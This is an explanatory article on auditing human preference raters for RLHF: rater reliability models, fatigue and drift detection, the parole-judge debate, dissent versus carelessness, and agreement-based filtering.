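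Shejole and colleagues use a different formula, σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))), in which β runs from −1 for a rater who reverses everything to 1 for an ideal rater. It differs from Crowd-BT most on obvious pairs. With a reward gap of 10, a Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.9 still errs 10% of the time, while a rater with β = 0.5 errs less than 1% of the time. Crowd-BT therefore better describes people who sometimes misclick or stop reading, and the other formula suits people who only find close calls difficult.

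Other versions estimate a rater's leanings. In *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues assume that a rater sometimes judges the items and sometimes responds to an irrelevant feature, such as position on the screen. Their model estimates how often each rater responds to irrelevant features and which ones attract them. An auditor could add output length as one of these features, but only after deciding that length is irrelevant. If longer outputs are better for some prompts, the model would count good judgment as bias.

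These models need a lot of data, and they help most when the data is bad. Shejole and colleagues compared them on FaceAge, which has 250,249 comparisons by 4,091 raters. The plain Bradley-Terry model put 79.01% of pairs in the right order, and the best rater-specific model put 79.21%. The organisers had already used known-answer items to remove the worst raters, which left little room for improvement. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 68.04% to 70.02%. The researchers then added fake raters to FaceAge who clicked at random, favoured one side or reversed their answers. As the share of fake raters grew to 44%, the plain model's ranking deteriorated sharply, while rankings from the models that estimate each rater's competence deteriorated much less.

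Estimates of rater expertise can be unreliable even when they rank the raters correctly. *REALM* (2026) trained language models on answers from raters of known expertise and estimated one expertise figure per rater. The estimates ranked the raters correctly in all 15 tests. On four datasets with more than two possible answers, raters with a true expertise of 0.9 got estimates between 0.81 and 0.99. But on a dataset with only two options, the reliable rater's estimate was only 0.28. Most preference labels have two options, so an auditor could reasonably use such estimates to decide whom to check first, but not to enforce a fixed cutoff.

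### Separating harsh raters from weak outputs

When raters grade outputs on a scale instead of choosing between two, an auditor also needs to estimate severity, a rater's steady tendency to score higher or lower than others. Exam boards have the same problem with essay markers, and a common solution is the many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Linacre published in 1989. It predicts how likely a rater is to give a score of k instead of k − 1:

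log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − λ − τ(k)

In this formula, θ is the quality of the output, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, λ is the rater's severity, and τ(k) is the extra hurdle for reaching score k. Suppose θ is 1.5, δ is 0, and the hurdle for a 6 is 0.5. When the choice is between a 5 and a 6, a rater of average severity (λ = 0) has log-odds of 1.0 of choosing the 6, which is a probability of about 73%. For a harsh rater with λ = 1.5 scoring the same output, the probability is 38%. In the model, this difference comes from the rater's severity.

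Auditors can separate a rater's severity from the quality of the outputs only if the raters' work overlaps. Suppose one rater's scores average 4.0 and another's average 5.5. If they never judge the same outputs, and no other raters connect them, nobody can tell whether the first rater is harsh or had worse outputs to judge. But if they share 20 outputs and average 4.6 and 5.1 on those, about half a point of the gap comes from severity and the remaining point from the outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish mention three to five raters per output as typical, and warn that repeated ratings aren't enough if separate groups of raters never share outputs. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 sets of ratings, helped connect the 11,143 raters.

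In the hate speech corpus, a high score means a more hateful comment, so a "severe" rater is one who is reluctant to call a comment hateful. A developer could easily misread the term and flag severe raters for being too strict when they are actually lenient.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the model on the OpenAI summaries, which came from 19 sources, including several language models and human writers. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly harsh. One of the harsh raters, R10, also kept to the middle of the scale. Among the language models, T5 had the highest average raw score. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above the human-written summaries. R10's harsh scores had lowered the raw average of one of these two models.

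This is a good reason to check rater severity, but it is weak evidence for the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate Rasch model for each source because a joint model that included the source couldn't be estimated. Quality estimates from separate models may not share a scale, and many summaries had only one rater. They call the results a proof of concept.

The standard model also oversimplifies raters. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common versions give each rater one severity for everything they judge, though a rater may be harsher on some subjects than others. These versions also ignore the order of the work, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that severity can drift over time. Sometimes the scale is at fault. In the hate speech corpus, a question about genocide originally had five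 possible answers, but the corpus's creators reduced them to two after finding that raters weren't using the five steps in order.

### Putting each rater's reliability into training

An auditor can estimate raters' reliability first and then clean the labels, or a developer can estimate it during training, as *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does. *RE-PO* starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model, and adds one reliability figure per rater, much like η in Crowd-BT.

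For each label, their method, also called RE-PO, combines the rater's reliability with the language model's own prediction. Suppose the language model gives only a 30% chance that the output the rater chose is really better. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, the probability that the label is correct is:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

If the rater's reliability is 0.6, the label has a 39% probability of being correct. Training then gives 39% of the label's weight to the rater's choice and 61% to the other output. The rater's new reliability is the average probability that their labels are correct, and the cycle repeats.

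Huang and colleagues' method, RGPO, applies Dawid and Skene's calculation before training. It drops pairs that come out as ties and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree. Both teams measured success on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won, adjusted to remove the advantage of longer answers.

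| Method | Dataset | Language model | Ordinary DPO | With rater reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RE-PO | MultiPref | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RGPO | MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO | MultiPref | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| RGPO | HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RGPO | HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3% | 46.4% |

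These gains of 1 to 4 points are useful, but the results don't show that they come from knowing who the raters are. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater's identity, and this still improved the results. Cao and colleagues got their largest gain, 7 points, on a dataset without any rater identities, where they treated the labels as if one rater had supplied them all. Much of the benefit may come from giving doubtful labels less weight, regardless of who supplied them.

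RGPO also treated many more MultiPref pairs as ties, 29% compared with 12% under a simple vote, so dropping ambiguous pairs could explain some of its gain. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler filter, which removed the pairs raters felt least sure about. The filter raised Llama-3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2 only from 35.6% to 36.1%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it raised the win rate from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's improvement to 46.6%. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit by asking raters how confident they are, without building rater profiles. With Qwen2.5-7B trained on MultiPref, RGPO lowered the Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%.

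Another weakness of RE-PO as an audit tool is that it scores raters partly by whether they agree with the language model they are helping to train. A rater who consistently corrects one of the model's recurring faults will look unreliable, at least until the model improves. Cao and colleagues prove that their estimates converge on each rater's true reliability if the model's predictions are perfectly calibrated, but they acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could cause the method to treat wrong labels as reliable.

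### When there is no single true answer

Most of these methods assume that each item has one true answer, or each output one true quality, and that raters differ only in how well they report it. This assumption makes sense for a question about the capital of Australia, but less for advice to the user who has just lost their job, because careful raters can disagree about that advice.

Suppose ten raters agree on 80% of pairs. On the other 20%, seven always choose the practical output and three always choose the comforting one. Dawid and Skene's method will treat the majority's answers as the truth and estimate that the other three raters are about 80% accurate, counting their minority view as error. Their votes will then carry less weight on every pair. If the raters split this way on every pair, the three would score close to 0%, and the method would treat their reversed answers as further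 support for the majority.

Huang and colleagues reply that their "true preference" is only a statistical summary of varied opinions and isn't meant to impose one correct answer. But a rater's reliability score still falls as their answers move away from that summary. Whether this is fair depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes one view that treats labels as evidence about something the developer wants to find out, so it makes sense to give more weight to more reliable raters. It places Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant under this view, yet Anthropic chose not to filter raters by agreement. Anthropic banned only a few people who supplied very poor data, and hoped that a larger and more varied set of labels would serve about as well as a smaller, carefully checked one.

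Ghafouri and colleagues go further, objecting that some items may have no preference to recover. A confusion matrix will still assign a probability that one greeting is better than another.

Some items are harder than others, even when they have a true answer. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) criticise Dawid and Skene's model for leaving out item difficulty, and add it. Suppose two equally skilled raters are right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of the first rater's pairs are easy but only 20% of the second's are, the first will be right 88% of the time and the second 67%. Huang and colleagues maintain that their reliability scores allow for difficulty because the method estimates the true preferences at the same time. This probably helps a little, since an uncertain item counts only partly against each rater, but the model still gives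 a rater the same error rates on every item. Assigning items at random would do more to make raters' scores comparable.

### When most raters share an error

All of these methods assign higher confidence to an answer as more raters agree on it, which is only justified if the raters make their mistakes independently. If three raters who are each right 90% of the time choose the same output, the weighted vote gives that output a 99.9% chance of being better. But if all three choose the wrong output because they believe the same popular myth about wasps, the vote still gives it 99.9%, and a fourth rater who believes the myth raises that figure further. Raters' mistakes also stop being independent if they confer or, where their pay depends on agreement, try to guess what the others will choose.

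In Hosseini and colleagues' simulations, their method learned the correct reward in all 200 runs when three experts were reliable and one reversed every preference. With one reliable expert and three who reversed, it learned the opposite of the correct reward in all 200. Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the formula can't distinguish the two cases. With ten experts, the method succeeded almost every time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, and failed when they were outnumbered. When training began from large random rewards instead of zero, the success rate with three reliable experts out of four fell to 36%.

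Real raters rarely reverse every judgment, but they can easily share a narrower bias, such as a preference for longer or more cautious outputs. The raters with the strongest bias may then get the highest reliability scores, and a rater who doesn't share it may look careless.

Shared items can't reveal this kind of error, but known-answer items can if the developer designs them to test for a suspected bias. For example, to test for excessive caution, a developer could write 30 pairs in which a direct output is correct and a hedged one withholds information the user needs. If 40 raters each judge all 30 pairs, the developer gets 1,200 judgments, enough to measure the group's bias quite precisely without storing individual scores. Someone who didn't write the raters' instructions should decide the correct answers, in case the instructions caused the bias.

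## Detecting fatigue and drift

The scores described so far average over all of a rater's work, so they can hide changes over time. Suppose one rater gets 5% of known-answer items wrong in the first four hours of a shift and 20% wrong in the last two, while another gets 10% wrong all day. If both work at a steady pace, each scores 90% overall, but a shorter shift would reduce only the first rater's error rate.

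Fatigue builds up during a shift and should fade with rest. Drift is a change in the rater's standards, such as a growing tolerance for hedged answers, and may persist after rest. An auditor can start to separate the two by comparing ratings from the last hour of one day with those from the first hour of the next.

### Separating tiredness from a change in the work

If errors rise during a shift, the rater may be tired, or the items may have become harder. For example, a platform might put short prompts at the front of the queue, or a rater who can skip items might leave the hard ones until last. Items may also get harder over several weeks if the developer starts collecting labels on outputs from a better model. The two outputs in each pair may then be closer in quality, so raters will disagree more even if they are as careful as before.

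Randomising the order of items mostly prevents changes in their difficulty from being mistaken for changes in the raters. If software draws every item at random from one pool, items in the sixth hour will be no harder on average than those in the first. If the pool has to change, the auditor can hold back a reserve of first-week items and release a few each week. If accuracy falls only on the new items, the work has probably become harder, but if it also falls on the reserved items, the raters have probably changed.

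Known-answer items need to appear both early and late in the shift, at positions the rater can't predict. Repeated items need more planning, because the gaps between showings have to be similar. An auditor could take items that a rater judged in the first hour of Monday's shift, then repeat half of them in the first hour of Thursday's shift and the other half in the last hour. The gaps are nearly the same, so a higher reversal rate in the last hour is a sign of tiredness.

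The auditor should compare each rater with their own early-shift results, because raters who work long shifts may differ from those who don't. In *WarBias* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, raters accepted or rejected sets of sentences in an app, and they rejected fewer later in a session. This was partly because the people who worked long sessions rejected fewer throughout. But all six raters with 40 or more reviews also rejected fewer after their 20th card than before it. If nothing had changed, the chance of all six moving in that direction would be about 1 in 64. The raters could still have been learning rather than tiring, especially since the app explained every planted error they missed.

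### A regression of error on time worked

A logistic regression can make all these comparisons at once. If p is the chance that a rater gets a known-answer item wrong, then:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a(rater) + b(item) + c × hours + d × weeks

- a(rater) is each rater's usual tendency to make errors. It absorbs steady differences between people, so careless raters who happen to work long shifts don't create a false fatigue effect.
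- b(item) is the difficulty of each item. It absorbs any tendency for hard items to come up late, provided that several raters judge each item at different hours.
- c is the change for each hour since the rater's last long break. This is the estimate of fatigue.
- d is the change for each week on the project. A positive value suggests drift, and a negative value suggests learning.

Suppose a rater has a 10% chance of getting a typical item wrong at the start of a shift, and c is 0.15. After six hours without a long break, the log-odds of an error will have risen from −2.2 to −1.3, which is a 21% chance.

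The estimate of c still includes anything else that changes with the hour. Practice lowers errors during a shift while fatigue raises them, and c measures only the net effect. If everyone starts at nine, c also includes the effect of the time of day. Varying start and break times helps separate these effects, because a break relieves tiredness without erasing practice. Raters who tire quickly may also go home early, which leaves more resilient raters in the sixth hour and makes c too small.

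This formula uses the same c for every rater, and estimating a separate one for each rater takes far more data. Suppose a rater judges 30 known-answer items early in a shift and 30 late, with true error rates of 10% and 20%. The rater has an 18% chance of making no more errors late than early. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the auditor would need about 200 items from each period, or 20 shifts with 10 early items and 10 late items in each. But if 40 raters each judge 30 items early and 30 late, the auditor can estimate the group's 10-point rise to within about 3 points, and can therefore learn that shifts are too long well before learning which raters tire fastest.

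### Evidence from exam markers and content raters

Language tests provide some of the best evidence on fatigue, because people score spoken answers and essays for hours at a time. In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) compared 72 raters scoring spoken answers for the TOEFL, an English test, under four schedules. The schedules differed in the length of the shift and of each session within it. The raters scored about 14,000 responses, of which 5,446 already had "true" scores. Raters with shorter shifts or sessions were more productive, accurate and consistent on average. Accuracy and consistency were highest with a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions.

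Ling and colleagues could use the true scores to measure accuracy directly instead of inferring it from agreement. But accuracy was high overall, and scoring speech is different from choosing between two chatbot answers. A developer could sensibly copy the two-hour sessions, but would have to measure the benefit on its own tasks.

An essay marker's scoring can change for reasons other than fatigue. *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks* (Mahshanian and Shahnazari, 2020) mentions sequencing and timing alongside fatigue as possible influences on language test scores. For example, a marker who reads an average essay straight after five excellent ones may mark it down even when not tired. To look for slower drift, an auditor can let each marker's severity in the Rasch model vary from week to week, as long as each week includes essays with known scores so that the weeks can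 be compared. In pairwise choices, severity cancels out, so the auditor would look for a changing bias instead, such as a growing preference for longer outputs.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to explain a decline in agreement afterwards. Three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, over about ten weeks. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Raw agreement between any two raters fell from about 94% of tweets to about 68%.

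The researchers suspected that raters were labeling without much thought, because the average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. This is weak evidence, because careful raters would produce runs of about 1.6 if the tweets came in random order with the final dataset's mix of labels, and longer runs if a batch had more neutral tweets. An auditor who uses run length should compare it with the run length in a shuffled copy of the same labels.

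The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three student raters labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. But the raters spread their work out more in the later batches, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from tiredness, drift or the coursework deadlines that Abdulmumin and colleagues also mention. The raters could also have been talking to each other. The software hid their labels from each other, but all three labelled the same tweet within a minute 901 times, so they must have been working through the list in step. If they were talking, agreement was artificially high at the start, and part of the decline was a return to normal. Repeating some first-batch tweets in the seventh batch would have helped to settle the question.

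*Minority Reports* (2025), a study of people labelling images, states that workers' ability varies with how long they have gone without rest. It plots how often they disagreed with the majority in each calendar hour. This is a poor measure of fatigue, because at 3 p.m. one worker may have just started while another is in their seventh hour of work.

### The parole judges

The most famous evidence of fatigue in professional judgment comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session, and returned to about 65% after a break.

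The decline remained after the researchers allowed for differences between judges, the severity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonments and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan. They suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down, and that worn-down judges take the easier option of leaving the prisoner where they are. The drop to nearly zero depends on relatively few late cases. When they looked at only 80% of the cases in each session, the drop was about 45 percentage points instead of 65.

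That same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases wasn't random. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session. Those prisoners were also less likely to get parole. The interviewees also said that judges might try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted after they controlled for legal representation.

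Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, pointed out that this reply didn't say whether the decline was as steep as before, and raised a subtler objection about when sessions end. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Suppose a judge wants to stop for lunch at a set time and can roughly guess, perhaps from the thickness of the file, how long the next case will take. In Glöckner's simulation, with five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases are favourable, their share among the cases that fit is:

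(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%

A simulated judge with no bias or fatigue still produced a steep decline in the rate of favourable rulings from randomly ordered cases, followed by a jump after lunch. This happened because the judge left longer cases, which are more often favourable, until after lunch. The drop was larger when the simulation left out the last 5% of each session's cases, as Danziger and colleagues had done in their graph.

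Glöckner acknowledges that this explains only part of the drop, perhaps 15 to 45 points. It doesn't easily explain why the first cases of the day did so well. But the original effect is implausibly large for mental depletion to have caused it. Glöckner converts it to a standardised difference of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. A replication study of depletion in 23 laboratories found a difference of only 0.04.

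Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), including two of the original authors, analysed new data from the same setting in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. In 804 rulings, they found a weaker decline in the parole rate, from about 60% to 30%. After controls, each later position in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 points over ten cases. Prisoners who appeared later had lawyers less often, but the decline appeared among prisoners both with and without lawyers. It was smaller but still present when the researchers dropped the last three cases of each session.

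Meier and colleagues also found no clear change in the length of cases during a session, which they count as evidence against Glöckner's explanation. The test was too imprecise to be strong evidence. If favourable cases take about two minutes longer, a 30-percentage-point fall in their share would shorten the average case by only about 40 seconds.

Case order therefore seems likely to have some effect, but probably less than half as large as originally reported, and fatigue is only one possible cause, alongside hunger and mood. The two papers also differ on how the order was set. The 2011 paper states that the arrival of the prisoners' lawyers determined it. In the 2025 paper, officials say that the prison service set it at random, with some changes when vans or lawyers were late.

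Rater records can be misleading in the same way. A rater who sees that the next item has two 900-word outputs may leave it until after lunch, so the items just before a break will tend to be short. If short outputs tend to deserve lower scores, the rater will appear to get harsher as lunch approaches. A developer can avoid this by having software choose the next item and logging how it chose.

### Strain that many raters share

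If tired raters click at random, the developer can average out much of the noise by collecting more labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a problem that more labels wouldn't solve. Their hypothesis is that stressful or distressing work shifts many raters' preferences in the same direction. In their model, the share of labels that favour output A is:

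p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the chance that an unstrained rater prefers A, δ is how much strain changes that chance, and f is the share of labels that come from strained raters. In one of the paper's examples, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points. A pair that would have split 50–50 then splits 53–47, and collecting more labels doesn't correct the shift.

The reward gap for this pair moves from 0 to log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Training can amplify this shift. In the ideal case, the odds of the model writing A instead of B rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

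Raters who work under the same conditions provide less information than the same number of independent raters. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1. Together they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters (1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1)). As with any error that most raters share, agreement rates won't reveal the problem, and neither will testing the reward model on more labels from the same workforce.

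Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favour answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the user without conditions and delay practical advice. For the user who has just lost their job, strained raters would more often choose comfort over a list of steps. The paper makes five predictions:

1. Raters prefer unconditionally validating answers more as their total exposure to distressing content grows.
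2. Affected models show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models trained by different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. When users are in distress, affected models spend more of the answer on validation and less on directing them to advice or help.
5. On borderline prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often and give stock refusals less often.

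The paper reports no measured effect, and its numbers are illustrative. Most of its evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with little from preference rating. Predictions 2 to 5 concern finished models, which could show much the same pattern if a company had deliberately trained them to be warm on emotional topics. Only the first prediction is directly about raters, and testing it requires data that developers and vendors keep private.

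A developer could run a short-term version of this test without deliberately upsetting anyone. If the order of items is random, some raters will have seen more distressing prompts in the past hour than others. The developer can check whether those raters choose the comforting answer more often than the others on the same later items. Testing for strain that builds up over months would require longer records. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the later labels were worse, since someone who has just read twenty messages from people in distress may have a better idea of what such users need.

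### Response time and mouse activity

Timestamps are cheaper to collect than answers to known-answer items, but response time is a poor guide to accuracy, and a rater who speeds up is not necessarily tired. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI model had suggested, and the correlation between the time they spent and their accuracy was below 0.04. The raters in Abdulmumin and colleagues' study sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but the biggest speed-up came while agreement was stable. They also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they didn't.

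Raters can speed up because they are getting better at the task. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes crowd workers who judged whether statements were true. The workers spent much longer on the first statements than on the last, and the paper attributes this to learning. They also ran fewer searches as they went on, which the paper attributes to fatigue, boredom or learning.

Response time is useful for catching labels made too quickly for careful reading. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word outputs take two and a half minutes to read, so a rater who chooses after five seconds hasn't read them. A single fast label may have an innocent explanation, such as an obvious mistake in the first line, but a long run of them is a good reason to send that rater some items with known answers.

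Mouse activity is even harder to interpret. A careful rater may not touch the mouse for a minute while reading a long output, and a bored one may scroll constantly. An auditor would need many known-answer items to find out whether mouse movement predicts errors on a particular task, and could use those items to measure errors directly instead.

Some researchers would go further and assign work according to raters' mood and tiredness. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tests such a system on simulated annotators, whose fatigue rises after set numbers of items. Real raters may not tire so predictably. A developer that stores estimates of their mood also takes on legal risks that it could avoid by scheduling regular breaks for everyone.

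## Deciding what to do about a rater who stands out

An audit will flag some raters, for example because they often disagree with others, reverse their own choices or make more errors each month. The developer can rewrite the instructions, retrain the rater, assign them different work, give their labels less weight, model their judgments separately, or drop them. The wrong choice can make the reward model worse. For example, a developer who drops a rater to remove the noise from careless labels loses information if that rater was dissenting rather than careless.

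### Four checks before acting

An auditor can narrow down the cause by asking four questions, starting with the cheapest:

1. Does the rater differ from the others by more than chance would produce? If not, the auditor should collect more shared items before doing anything else.
2. Does the rater give the same answers to repeated items? If not, the rater may be careless or tired, or may have no firm preference on those items.
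3. Where do the disagreements fall? A careless rater disagrees on all kinds of items. A rater with a different opinion disagrees mostly on certain topics, or on items that also divide other raters.
4. Do the rater's answers follow the written instructions? The auditor can ask the rater to explain a sample of them. A rater who has broken a clear rule needs retraining. If the rater's answers fit the instructions as well as the majority's do, then either the instructions are ambiguous or the raters really disagree.

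The fourth question is worth asking even though it takes a conversation, because the answer can change an auditor's conclusion. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, raters reviewed their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted answers that they accepted as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of a comment, which the raters usually recognised as valid. They may have been generous to each other, but an auditor who looked only at the original 34% would have blamed them for differences between answers that they considered equally correct.

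### Two raters with the same agreement rate

Suppose Kim and Lee judge the same 200 pairs of answers. Nearly all the other raters agree on 120 of the pairs, but they split about 60–40 on the remaining 80, which are mostly answers to users in distress. Kim clicks at random on about half of the pairs, regardless of their content. Lee reads everything but almost always prefers the comforting answer for users in distress, while most of the other raters prefer practical steps.

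| | Typical rater | Kim | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the majority, all 200 pairs | 162 (81%) | 130 (65%) | 130 (65%) |
| Agrees on the 120 clear pairs | 114 (95%) | 86 (72%) | 114 (95%) |
| Agrees on the 80 contested pairs | 48 (60%) | 44 (55%) | 16 (20%) |
| Repeats the same answer, out of 30 | 26 | 18 | 28 |
| Gets easy known-answer items right, out of 40 | 39 | 29 | 39 |

Chance can't explain either rater's 65% agreement with the majority. A typical rater would match the majority on an expected 162 pairs, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 130 is more than six standard deviations too low. With only 20 shared pairs in the same proportions, the evidence would be much weaker, because about one typical rater in 20 would match the majority on 13 pairs (65%) or fewer.

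The other rows show that Kim does badly on everything, including items with obvious answers. Lee is as accurate as anyone on clear pairs and more self-consistent than most, and nearly all of Lee's disagreements concern one kind of prompt. If the instructions say only "choose the more helpful answer", Lee hasn't broken them.

A weighting formula that uses a single accuracy figure per rater would give Kim and Lee the same weight, log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.6. Lee's 95% accuracy on clear pairs would justify a weight of about 2.9 on those pairs, so the formula would waste most of what Lee contributes there.

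Lee might still be following a crude rule. If the rule were "pick the longer output", Lee would probably have misjudged many of the clear pairs in which the shorter output was better. But a narrower rule, such as "pick any answer that opens with sympathy", could produce the same numbers as careful judgment. To test for such a rule, the auditor could write a few pairs in which the sympathetic answer also contains dangerous advice. If Lee still picks that answer, Lee isn't weighing comfort against usefulness.

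### Evidence that disagreement carries information

Several papers in 2022 challenged researchers' usual practice of treating most disagreement with the majority as error. Maarten Sap and colleagues found that raters' beliefs affect their toxicity labels. For example, conservative raters were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, as Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens recount in *NUTMEG* (2025). Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained models to predict each rater's labels as a separate task. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the result shows that such models can outperform ones trained on the majority vote when the task is subjective. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced "jury learning", which trains a model on every combination of rater and item so that it can retain dissenting views.

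These papers show that many disagreements follow a pattern, but not that the dissenting labels are right. If the written instructions count a particular slur as toxic, a rater who doesn't label it toxic has made an error, whatever beliefs led to it. But the same label is a fair report of the rater's view if the instructions leave the definition of toxicity to the rater.

More recent work has looked for evidence that dissenting raters are paying attention. In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, raters highlighted the words that justified their labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts on which raters disagreed about whether the language was hateful or only offensive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two raters' highlighted words was 0.586 when they chose different labels and 0.568 when they chose the same one, a difference that could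 easily be chance. So the raters had mostly noticed the same words but had different thresholds for calling them hateful. This is fairly good evidence against careless reading, although even a hurried rater would probably highlight an obvious slur. With three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, the paper couldn't establish whether the different thresholds were cultural or personal.

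*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found two recurring differences among the raters of GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts labelled by emotion. Some raters assigned several emotions to a text much more readily than others. Raters also differed in which similar emotions they merged or kept apart, even after the analysis allowed for how many labels each person tended to use. An auditor should make the same allowance before deciding that a rater has unusual views about a topic, since a general habit can look like a specific disagreement. A developer who deletes rater identifiers early for privacy can no longer detect either pattern.

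### What filters remove in practice

A filter that ranks raters by agreement should remove careless ones first. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They needed datasets whose creators had marked some raters as spam but kept them in the data, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. One was DICES-350, which Lora Aroyo and colleagues built in 2023 to capture varied views on the safety of chatbot conversations. In it, 123 raters each judged the same 350 items on a three-point scale, and 19 were marked as spam. The other was a survey in which 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 were marked as spam.

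Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by three scores and removed progressively more of the lowest scorers. One score was a rater's average Cohen's kappa with the other raters. Another came from MACE, a model in which a rater either gives the true answer or "spams" in a personal pattern. The last came from CrowdTruth, which measures agreement but penalises raters less for disagreeing on ambiguous items.

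On the Mechanical Turk survey, no cutoff on any of the three scores classified raters more accurately than removing nobody. Each spammer removed adds one correct classification and each genuine rater removed subtracts one, so every cutoff must have removed at least as many genuine raters as spammers. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE beat removing nobody only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters. They did best when they removed 2–4%, or three to five people, although 19 were marked as spam. When more than about 5% of raters were removed, every method moved the average labels further from those of the genuine raters.

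The filters struggled partly because they were built to catch random clickers. Most of the real spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to keep giving the same answer. A rater who always answers "safe" will agree with the majority whenever most raters say "safe", which may be most of the time. In simulations, all three methods caught random clickers well, but only MACE caught raters who always gave the most common answer, and only on DICES-350.

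This warning is serious for safety ratings but applies less to pairwise preferences. If software randomises which side each output appears on, a rater who always clicks left will agree with the majority only about half the time, which makes them easy to spot. The spam labels could also be wrong, since they came from earlier checks by the datasets' creators. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence that doesn't depend on agreement, such as response times and questions with known answers.

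An agreement filter can remove a much larger share of a minority group than of the workforce as a whole. Suppose 200 equally careful raters judge 100 shared items. Of these raters, 180 agree with the majority 80% of the time on average, and the other 20 belong to a group that averages 70% because its members see some topics differently. If the developer removes the 20 raters with the lowest agreement, about 14 of them will come from that group, and its share of the workforce will fall from 10% to about 3%.

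### Raters who paste in a chatbot's answers

Some raters ask a chatbot which output is better and submit its answer. A chatbot will often give the same verdict twice, get easy known-answer items right and agree with most people, so these raters can pass all the usual checks. A reward model trained on their labels learns the chatbot's preferences, including its biases, instead of people's. If many raters use similar chatbots, they will also make the same errors. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* notes that chatbot use can make workers' output more alike.

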